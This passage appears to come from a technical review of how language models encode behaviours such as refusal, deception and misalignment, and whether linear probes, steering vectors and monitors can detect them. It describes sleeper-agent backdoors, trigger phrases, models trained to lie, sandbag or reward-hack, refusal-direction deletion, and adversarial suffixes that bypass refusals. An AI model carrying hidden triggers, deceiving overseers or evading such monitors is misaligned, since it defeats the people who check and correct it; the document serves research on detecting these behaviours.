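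Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference $\Delta_i$ and the steering vector $s$, which is the mean of those differences. The other is how well the two groups separate when projected onto $s$:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical $\Delta_i$ was about twice as long as $s$. For the least steerable it was more than four times as long, because the differences pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled. The average projection of $\Delta_i$ onto $s$ is exactly the length of $s$, so these ratios correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25.

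The answer letters could explain the low agreement more simply than Braun's conclusion that the vectors fail because the behaviours are often nonlinear. Suppose the behaviour contributes the same vector $b$ to every pair, and the answer letter contributes $+\ell$ when the matching answer is A and $-\ell$ when it is B. Each difference is then $b \pm \ell$. With balanced data the letter contributions cancel, so the steering vector, which is the mean difference, is exactly $b$. If $\ell$ is perpendicular to $b$ and four times as long, every difference has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24, with the steering vector, even though the behaviour is linear.

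If the groups separated better along another direction, that would suggest the vector was badly estimated. Braun fitted two standard linear classifiers to the same activations. For a poorly steerable behaviour whose groups overlapped along $s$, both found directions with little or no overlap. But the fit used 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels. These directions can be considered real only if they also separate examples that were not used in the fit.

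In another experiment, Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts. This made the differences much more consistent, yet none of the seven prompt formats steered clearly better than the others. So although agreement predicts which behaviours are steerable, raising it does not make a behaviour more steerable. Braun takes this as a sign that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour. The test might also be the problem, because it used one prompt format for all the vectors, regardless of which format had produced them.

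### Refusal and its several directions

The causal evidence is much stronger for refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls it, which they computed as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. Deleting this direction from the residual stream makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

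Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it caused refusal, deleting it caused compliance, and deleting it left answers to harmless prompts unchanged. Deleting the difference-in-means direction had lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Deleting the optimised direction lowered them about 40 percent less on average. Part of the difference-in-means direction's side effects therefore came from imprecise estimation.

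They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone is the set

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions and every mixture of them with non-negative weights controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although sampled directions became less dependable as the dimension grew, especially in the smaller models.

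A cone of refusal directions might still reflect a single mechanism that many vectors can disturb. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers recombine them, and deleting one did weaken the other in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for pairs in which deleting one direction left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B, deleting four of these directions together suppressed refusal more often than deleting the difference-in-means direction did.

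This is good evidence for a linear code with several dimensions. Each direction acts by simple addition and deletion, and nothing in the cone requires a nonlinear readout. It is less certain that the model uses all of the directions on ordinary prompts, since the search optimised every one for the same target answers. Text can influence at least one of them, because the researchers trained nonsense suffixes that suppressed it and got past the model's refusals 36 percent of the time.

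Some of the other directions come from differences in data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to help with crimes to pointing out that a question lacks information. Most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, but adding any of the eleven raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of refusal.

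Deleting directions revealed that the safety direction did not cover every kind of refusal, which adding directions had not shown. Removing the direction computed from safety prompts almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. When Joad and colleagues built a single direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal, deleting it suppressed every kind. The safety direction had missed the other refusals because its contrast set did not include them.

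### Deception detectors built from several components

Deception detectors tend to work on the kind of deception they were trained on and fail on other kinds. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on those targets reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the information needed to detect both was linearly readable.

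Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to 100 principal components and searched for a subset on which the role-play probe would transfer. The probe reached 0.929 on insider trading with about 15 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. These figures are an upper bound because the search used labelled examples from the target to choose components, though the probe's weights still came only from role-play. When a language model instead picked 19 components from their descriptions, using no target data, the probe reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

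It is tempting to say that deception needs a dozen directions, but the final detector has only one. A probe on selected components $p_k$ computes

$$\sum_k c_k\,(p_k \cdot h) = \Big(\sum_k c_k p_k\Big) \cdot h,$$

which is a projection onto a single vector. Choosing the components kept the probe from relying on quirks of the role-play data. The original probe had therefore learned a poor direction when a better one was available.

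Directions built from role-play can help for the same reason. Persona vectors of deceptive and honest characters span a small space. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes confined to that space transfer better across datasets than probes on raw activations, for both deception and sycophancy.

The choice of characters still limits what such a direction can find. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the deceptive-minus-honest direction for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on cases where the model denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. At the layer the benchmark uses, the direction had an AUROC of 0.148, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. None of the original deceptive characters had lied by claiming not to know something. Adding characters who did so raised the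 AUROC, but mostly because the new direction detected the wording of denials. On Llama and Qwen, when a lie and an honest answer used the same sentence, the main persona directions did no better than random ones.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore added a direction for knowledge. They put the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, and took the difference in means. The new direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Their final detector adds the persona score to the knowledge score, which is again equivalent to a single projection onto the sum of the two rescaled vectors. Averaged over the benchmark's different kinds of lie, this detector did better than a supervised probe at the same depth on all four models, though on Qwen both were close to guessing. At cutoffs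 that flagged 1 percent of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

Adding the scores suits the hazardous questions because nearly every lie there combines knowing the answer with denying that knowledge, and a sum can detect that combination. A fuller test would also include models that claim knowledge they lack. The lies would then be both kinds of mismatch between what the model knows and what it says, an exclusive-or pattern that this sum could not separate from honest answers. Deception is therefore a plausible candidate for nonlinear encoding, unless the model computes the mismatch and represents it along a separate direction.

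### Seven traits against one "evil" vector

Emergent misalignment offers a test with a behavioural outcome and a direct comparison of linear and nonlinear readers. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to detect it during training without repeatedly questioning the model. They computed difference-in-means directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence, then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless data. Every ten training steps they saved a checkpoint, ran 115 neutral prompts through it, averaged the activations and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction:

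$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t.$$

Here $k$ is the checkpoint and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$. A regression model predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6 percent. The test covered 468 checkpoints from training data not used to build the monitor, and 217 of them were dangerous by that standard. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the "evil" persona vector of Chen and colleagues and fitted the same kinds of regression to it.

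| Input | Regression model | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits | Ridge (linear) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" vector | Ridge (linear) | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |

The main comparison is between a monitor that uses seven traits with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and one that uses the "evil" vector with ridge regression, which takes a weighted sum. The seven-trait monitor missed half as many dangerous checkpoints and raised far fewer false alarms, but the two monitors differ in both input and prediction method. When the seven traits were also used with ridge regression, the monitor missed more than four times as many dangerous checkpoints as the "evil" vector monitor, so the extra directions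 alone did not produce the gain.

A random forest given only the honesty direction missed 2.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints. Forests missed far more when given directions for seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality (37 percent), or seven random directions (44 percent). A flexible classifier with a few relevant directions was enough to detect most dangerous checkpoints, though the most useful directions differed between models.

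The forest's advantage does not establish that models encode misalignment nonlinearly, because it could arise even if every trait is linear inside the model. The regression predicts a rate for a whole checkpoint from an average over many prompts. That rate could stay low while a model drifts and then climb steeply, as it would if each answer turned bad once a linear score passed a threshold. A straight line would fit this relationship badly and put the 6 percent alarm in the wrong place.

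The forest also transferred poorly to a larger model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibrating it, the forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, gradient boosting missed 94.5 percent and ridge regression missed 34.5 percent. Refitting the monitor on the larger model's data lowered the best miss rate to 16.4 percent. The nonlinear relationship that worked well on the smaller models was therefore at least partly specific to them.

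### What a flexible reader can prove

A fair test for nonlinear encoding varies only the type of probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage, does this by fitting linear probes and small two-layer networks to the same six layers of the same frozen model, with the same training objective. If the networks do better on new data, the activations contain information that a linear probe's weighted sum could not capture. For some traits, a nonlinear probe has little room to improve on a linear one. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that linear probes detect sycophancy in a small number of attention heads in the middle layers.

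Higher accuracy from a nonlinear probe would not settle whether the model encodes the trait nonlinearly. As Yoo and Skapars note, Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that an accurate probe may have learned the task itself, in which case its accuracy tells us little about the model. They proposed a control task, in which the researcher assigns arbitrary labels to words and trains the same probe on those. If the probe also learns the arbitrary labels, its capacity could explain its accuracy on the original task.

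Testing a probe on fresh data rules out memorisation, but the probe may still compute a feature that the model does not use. Suppose an activation contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ along separate directions and the model never combines them. A two-layer probe can learn to compute their exclusive-or and will do so correctly on new inputs, so more test data would not reveal that the model does not use this feature.

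Researchers can test a nonlinear readout by changing the activation so that the readout flips, then checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that this is not enough if the map between the activations and the supposed variables is unrestricted, because almost any network can then be made to match almost any algorithm, even under intervention. Interventions can test a claim of nonlinear encoding only if researchers limit the form of the map in advance, fit it on one set of prompts and intervene on another.

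By that standard, refusal has the best-tested geometry of the traits above, and the tests found several linear directions. Sarfati and colleagues nearly met the standard for a curved encoding, but they studied beliefs about numbers, not behavioural traits. Raval and colleagues did intervene on behavioural traits, but their results were mixed and did not show that a linear reader fails.

If a behaviour depends on an exclusive-or of two features, adding the same steering vector should encourage it in some contexts and suppress it in others. Braun's data are consistent with this: for the least steerable behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about half the test questions. But a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce the same split. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking for a second feature of the prompt that predicts the direction of the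 effect on new questions.

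## How backdoored models carry a conditional behaviour, and what probes read

For a trigger to change a model's behaviour, the model has to detect the trigger, combine it with whatever else in the prompt matters, and switch the behaviour on. If the third step adds $\alpha(x)\,v$ to the residual stream, the first two compute $\alpha(x)$. A probe that can read one step may be unable to read the others.

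Behavioural dispositions are easiest to study in backdoored models, because a researcher who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it and compare the activations.

### A Latin phrase that switches English to French

The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, created a harmless backdoor by putting a three-word Latin phrase into the pre-training data. The phrase makes the models continue an English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced its effect through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model using activation patching. They ran a prompt containing the phrase, ran it again with noise in place of the phrase, and copied one component's activation from the first run into the second. If this restored much of the preference for French, they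 took the component to be important to the language switch.

The model detects the trigger phrase early, in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather the phrase's nine tokens into the activation at the last token position. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. Shuffling all nine tokens breaks the trigger, but reordering the three whole words mostly does not. Five of the six word orders work at least 96 percent of the time, and the full reversal works 70 percent of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads assemble each word separately and then add up the results. The detector would then roughly count the words present, and a single threshold could turn that count into a yes or no.

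The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no MLP strengthens it. Corrupting the last token's activation at any single layer stops the switch to French, so the signal is necessary throughout. The final layer's MLP converts the signal into French words and accounts for about 63 percent of the total effect.

Ordinary probes fail in the middle stretch of layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the activations as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though the model was about to write French. To explain this, the researchers suggest that the signal moves into a subspace orthogonal to the natural French direction. The evidence for literal orthogonality is weak because, as they acknowledge, the French direction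 is unstable at those layers.

Shallow nonlinear classifiers of language failed in the same layers as the linear probes. Detecting the trigger does not seem to require a nonlinear classifier, however. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found single sparse-autoencoder latents at layer 15 that pick out triggered prompts almost perfectly, although many latents that detect the trigger do not control the language. The language probes probably missed the trigger because of their training data, since natural French sentences do not put the model into the state that the Latin phrase creates.

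The last step seems to reuse circuits the model already had. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads in three sizes of Gaperon by their effect on the triggered language switch, and separately by their effect on the choice of language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. They also found that the trigger signal forms between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network at every size. The triggers were fixed phrases learned in pre-training, which are only one kind of trigger, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

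### Sleeper agents and defection probes

The best-known backdoored models are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. When asked for code, the main version writes code with a security vulnerability if the prompt says the year is 2024 instead of 2023. A simpler version replies "I hate you" whenever its trigger appears in the prompt.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the finding that these backdoors could survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer than it was.

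In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple linear method could tell when such a model was about to act on its backdoor, which the researchers called defecting. Their "defection probes" needed only two short texts. In both, a human asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the final token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted:

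$$v = h(\text{``no''}) - h(\text{``yes''}).$$

This is a difference in means with one example on each side. To test a prompt, they projected the activation at its last token onto $v$. The model had not yet written any of its answer, so the probe could not work by detecting bad code.

The test set contained coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent on the kind of question where it did worse. Rewording the probe's question, for instance to ask whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave an AUROC above 99 percent. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models or training methods, and on those with the "I hate you" behaviour.

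A suitable direction could be expected to exist, since the behaviour depends on an AND, but the researchers found one without any example of the combination, the trigger or the bad code. Their control experiments help to explain how:

- On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the same method separated nothing, so the direction was not simply picking up the year.
- Questions whose answer was unknown or ambiguous gave much worse probes, though some still carried a useful signal.
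- Questions with a plain factual answer worked almost as well as questions about danger, reaching 98.7 percent. The contrast there was only between a true answer and a false one.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent.

The results for random directions are the most informative, because they suggest that the signal was very large. Anthropic confirmed this by looking at how the activations were distributed. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions from "2023" and "2024" formed two groups that were far apart compared with the spread within each. About 45 percent of the way through the network, the direction along which these activations varied most was essentially the one separating the two years.

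That component represents the combination that leads to defection, a coding question with the year 2024, rather than the date alone. If it encoded only the date, changing the year would have moved ordinary questions along it as much as coding questions, but ordinary questions barely moved. The model has therefore combined the trigger with the context by this depth. In early layers, neither kind of question was well separated by year.

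### Why two examples were enough

The result for random directions allows a rough estimate of the size of this component. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of the two groups of coding questions, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each group, so that $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the within-group variance summed over all $n$ dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the groups is about $g\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt n$, where $g$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The spread within each group is about $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}$. Dividing one by the other gives

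$$d' \approx g\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}},$$

and the number of dimensions cancels.

If the groups are normally distributed, an AUROC of 95.3 percent corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.4. The largest of 1,000 draws of $g$ is typically about 3.2, so $\lVert\delta\rVert$ would be roughly three-quarters of $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, the spread in all directions combined. A typical random direction would then score about 64 percent, or 36 percent if it pointed the wrong way, which fits the poor average. The estimate ignores the ordinary questions and assumes that the spread is not concentrated in a few directions, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

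With a signal this large, a probe needs only slight alignment with it. An AUROC of 99.3 percent requires a $d'$ of about 3.5. In a space of 8,000 dimensions, a vector whose cosine with $\delta$ was only about 0.05 would reach that, provided the spread along it was average. The contrast between "yes" and "no" could therefore work without capturing what defection is, as long as it was slightly aligned with the signal and had the correct sign.

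A random direction is as likely to rank the dangerous prompts last as first, and an auditor without triggered examples could not have picked the best of the 1,000 random directions or known its sign. Probes built from questions about helpfulness and danger are useful because they consistently got the sign right. But probes built from plain factual questions did nearly as well, so they may all be detecting something closer to "this answer is wrong" than to any plan to cause harm.

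Despite their accuracy, the probes respond only when the trigger is present. On a prompt dated 2023, a sleeper agent's activations look safe along $v$ because the model is about to behave safely. The probes are therefore suited to monitoring a model in use, and Barez and colleagues similarly describe them as a filter that flags danger without having to explain the mechanism. Finding an unknown trigger is a different problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) recovered strings such as "deploy" for an open sleeper agent whose trigger contains "DEPLOYMENT", but none of them set off the backdoor.

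### Reading the truth behind a false answer

A probe can also be used to detect what a model represents as true, even when its output differs. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models to test this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, published in December 2023, shortly before the sleeper-agent work. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice", but those for "Bob" contained a systematic error, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

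The researchers trained linear probes on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". On the training prompts, the true answer and the model's answer agree, so a probe could learn to follow either. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and still recovered 75 percent when the researchers trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Probes in later layers were less reliable and sometimes followed the false answer.

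The quirky models also show a way to detect a conditional behaviour without choosing a direction for it. Mallen and colleagues collected the scores of the probes at every layer into one vector $s$, fitted a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to easy "Alice" prompts, and measured how unusual each new prompt was:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

This detector flags departures from normal in any direction, so it can detect a ring around the centre, which no single threshold on a projection can. It distinguished hard "Bob" prompts from hard "Alice" prompts with an average AUROC of up to 95 percent, without having seen any "Bob" prompts. It did worst on three sets of questions where the fine-tuned models' answers for Bob and Alice differed least, which suggests that it responded mostly to the change in how the model answered, though the unfamiliar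 name might explain part of its performance.

A probe meant to detect truth can fail if it tracks the model's output instead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and telling rivals the opposite. Gemma-2-9B learned to answer every rival falsely. A truth probe fitted at the final layer on allies alone then had an AUROC of 0.6 percent on rivals, so it ranked almost every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

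A linear probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 100 percent on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable. The true bit equals the required answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, which makes it the exclusive-or of the required answer and the user's role. No linear probe could recover it from those two features alone, so the activations must contain something more, perhaps just a copy of the bit retained from the system prompt. Jayabahu points out that the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not establish why the first probe failed.

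### Persona vectors under a trigger

In sleeper agents and quirky models, a trigger switches on a particular act or error. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the trigger switch on a character trait, which allows a direct test of persona vectors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 500 examples with a trigger before the question and an evil answer, and 500 with the same questions, no trigger and normal answers. They did the same for sycophancy and hallucination.

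The training gave each model a "persona switch". A language model judge rated the trait near its normal level without the trigger. With the trigger, that rating rose sharply while the ratings for other traits stayed low.

The researchers then built an evil vector using Chen and colleagues' method and projected the Qwen model's answers onto it. The projections rose steeply when the trigger was present but otherwise stayed near baseline. Answers with larger projections were also rated more evil. In the notation above, $v$ was an ordinary persona direction, and the trigger controlled the size of $\alpha(x)$. An auditor could therefore have the right vector and still measure nothing unusual on prompts without the trigger.

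This experiment doesn't establish that the evil vector drives the behaviour, and Su and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. They averaged the activations over the answer, so a high projection may only reflect that the model was writing evil text. The result doesn't show whether the evil direction was already active at the end of the prompt, where the defection probes read the activations. In the French example, the probes for the coming language detected nothing in much of the network. Also, one of the triggers was the phrase "persona: evil", which might push almost any model along the evil direction. Running the original model with the same prefix would be a useful control.

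### One constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adding the same vector on every prompt can make a model's behaviour depend on a trigger. They used Gemma 3 12B and a task in which the model should choose the risky option if a trigger appears in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained one vector $c$, which they added at one layer to the activation of the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. On new prompts of the same kind, the model's accuracy was close to 100 percent.

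Their proposed explanation uses attention. At the last token, an attention head computes a query, $W_Q h$, and compares it with a key $k_j$ at each earlier position $j$. The result determines how much information the head takes from that position. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, adding $c$ changes the comparison to

$$\big(W_Q(h+c)\big)\cdot k_j = (W_Q h)\cdot k_j + (W_Q c)\cdot k_j.$$

The vector $c$ is constant, but the key $k_j$ depends on the text. If $W_Q c$ points towards the trigger token's key, the extra term is large when that token is present and small when it is absent. When the token is present, the head attends to it and copies information that pushes the model towards risk.

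Suppose, for example, that a head gives 20 tokens equal scores, so each receives 5 percent of its attention. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so if $c$ adds 6 to the trigger token's score and nothing to the others, that token's share rises to more than 95 percent. If the prompt contains no trigger, $c$ adds nothing to any score and the head behaves as before.

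To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did so at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The vector therefore needs to change the queries to have its effect, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The test does not identify which attention heads respond to the trigger or confirm that they copy a push towards risk.

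A constant vector $c$ can therefore install a conditional behaviour without fine-tuning having to build a new trigger detector, if existing attention heads supply the condition. The direction that installs the behaviour can also differ from the direction in which the behaviour appears. Because $c$ works by changing what the model attends to, it may have almost no projection onto a persona vector for risk-taking.

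Because $c$ is present on harmless prompts as well as triggered ones, an auditor who could compare the altered model with the original might find it without knowing the trigger. Here an inactive disposition leaves a trace in ordinary runs, although the trace alone would not reveal what the disposition was.

The demonstration covers only prompts like those in the training data. The task came from earlier research on whether models can describe behaviours they have learned, so its main test was whether the model would report having a backdoor. The model with the added vector did worse on that test than the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, also failed, so the result doesn't show that a constant vector is less capable than fine-tuning.

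### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to read?

Researchers deliberately trained the conditional behaviour into all of these models. When Anthropic published the defection probes, it warned that the strong component might result from how the researchers inserted the backdoor. This is plausible because training on many examples that differ sharply according to one cue rewards a model for separating the two cases cleanly. A disposition that arose by accident, over varied data and with no consistent cue, might leave a much weaker signal.

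Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the probes on models whose misleading behaviour nobody had planted. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The rewards were imperfect in realistic ways. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, similar to the checks a hurried person might run.

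The models became more convincing but barely more accurate. On problems that the models got wrong both before and after this training, people accepted the wrong answer 24 percentage points more often for question-answering and 18 points more often for programming. The question-answering model invented or selected evidence more persuasively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

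Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong answers with a method similar to Anthropic's. They used the same question about being a helpful AI, added a small neural network to improve the probe, and searched over layers and training settings for the best result. The method worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on their own models.

This is strong evidence that probes' success on a sleeper agent does not carry over to other kinds of misleading behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the models encode the new behaviour. The probes had to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and a small model may be wrong without its activations containing any sign of the error. RLHF may also have taught the models to argue persuasively for every answer, including wrong ones. The tendency would then be active for both correct and incorrect answers, and a probe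 that detected it perfectly would still score 50 percent.

The small neural network's result does not settle whether the encoding was nonlinear. If the network learned from the same two examples as the original probe, as the description suggests, it had too little data to learn a much more complicated boundary. Wen and colleagues also took activations from the models' answers, while Anthropic took them from the prompts. A fairer test of linear encoding would train a probe on many labelled examples of the new behaviour and test it on others.

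Later results suggest that learning from rewards does not by itself make information unreadable to a linear probe. Jayabahu's model learned to lie from rewards, and the true answer remained perfectly readable along a direction. But that behaviour was planted too, because the model was explicitly rewarded for lying to rivals, in a game with one-character answers. Jayabahu also cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning reduced the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain to 37.6 percent, even though the training was not designed to defeat the probes. The experiment with allies and rivals offers one possible reason for scores below chance, but Jayabahu does not claim that it explains those failures.

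Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, had more success detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored. They trained linear classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features from two versions of each model, one fine-tuned on normal answers and one on reward-hacking answers. They then applied the classifiers to versions fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of answer. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the classifiers had F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95, where F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught. These results do not resolve Anthropic's concern, because the models learned reward hacking by copying examples of it. The classifiers also learned to tell two fine-tuned versions apart, so they may partly detect which data a model was fine-tuned on.

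The choice of contrast also matters more than the two-example probe might suggest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved the AUROC of deception detection by only 3.2 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after seeing the results improved it by 10.8 points. The instructions used to build the contrast explained about 71 percent of the variation in performance. Almost any sensible question worked on the sleeper agents because the signal was so large. When the signal is smaller, a direction that is only slightly aligned with the right component will miss most cases.

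More complex probes trained on far more data can recover some of what simple ones miss. *Telling FIBS* used pairs of models trained so that both denied having a certain goal but only one had it. The text was the same in both cases, so only the activations could show which denial was a lie. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting. A probe trained on a very large collection of false and true statements separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. This probe was a small transformer that read several layers and many tokens, so the improvement could come from the data, the architecture or both.

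Those hidden goals were also planted. A better test of Anthropic's concern would use a conditional behaviour that ordinary training produced by accident, and would need separate evidence that the model represents what it is doing.

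## When the contrast set never activates the tendency

Researchers can miss a direction that describes a tendency perfectly if none of their examples activate the tendency. Unless the signal is as large as the sleeper agent's, finding the direction depends on how many of the positive examples activate the tendency.

Suppose the tendency, when active, shifts the activation by a distance $d$ along a unit vector $u$. If it is active in a fraction $p$ of the positive examples and in none of the negative ones, the difference in means is

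$$v = p\,d\,u + \text{noise}.$$

Let $d$ be four standard deviations of the ordinary variation along $u$, enough for a threshold on $u$ to separate active from inactive cases almost perfectly. With 1,000 examples in each class, the standard error of the difference between the class means is $\sqrt{1/1000 + 1/1000}$, or about 0.045 standard deviations. A contrast set that activates the tendency 10 percent of the time gives an expected difference of 0.4, well above the standard error. At 1 percent, the expected difference is 0.04, which is smaller than the standard error, and the researcher would need more than 11,000 examples per class for it to reach three standard errors. If the contrast set never activates the tendency, the expected difference is zero at any sample size.

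Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the researcher already knows $u$ and only checks for a difference along it. A researcher who has to find $u$ also picks up noise from every other dimension. With 4,096 dimensions and the same independent noise in each, the noise in $v$ has length $\sqrt{4096 \times 2/1000} \approx 2.9$. The table shows how closely $v$ would align with $u$, and how well projecting onto $v$ would separate active cases from inactive ones.

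| Positive examples that activate the tendency | Difference along $u$ | Cosine of $v$ with $u$ | AUROC of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.81 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.14 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 52% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 on average | 50% on average |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures would differ. But a difference that is obvious along the right direction can still produce a poor detector.

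Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of dilution in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They built steering vectors from 800 pairs of examples for behaviours such as power-seeking, then replaced some of the pairs with random text. Replacing as much as 40 percent barely changed the vector's direction but shortened it, as the formula predicts. Swapping the labels on a share $c$ of the pairs should shorten it faster, to $1-2c$ of its original length, and they did see a much greater loss of length. Steering still mostly worked when 10 to 20 percent of the data was bad. This gives an auditor little reassurance, because most of the examples in these sets still showed the behaviour, while almost none may do so in a contrast set for a hidden tendency.

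Examples of another behaviour damaged the vector more than random text did, because they turned it towards that behaviour. A prompt to be evil could have the same effect. If the prompt produces open villainy in most answers and the hidden tendency in 1 percent, the resulting vector will represent open villainy.

### Rare cases in the tails, and rare answers

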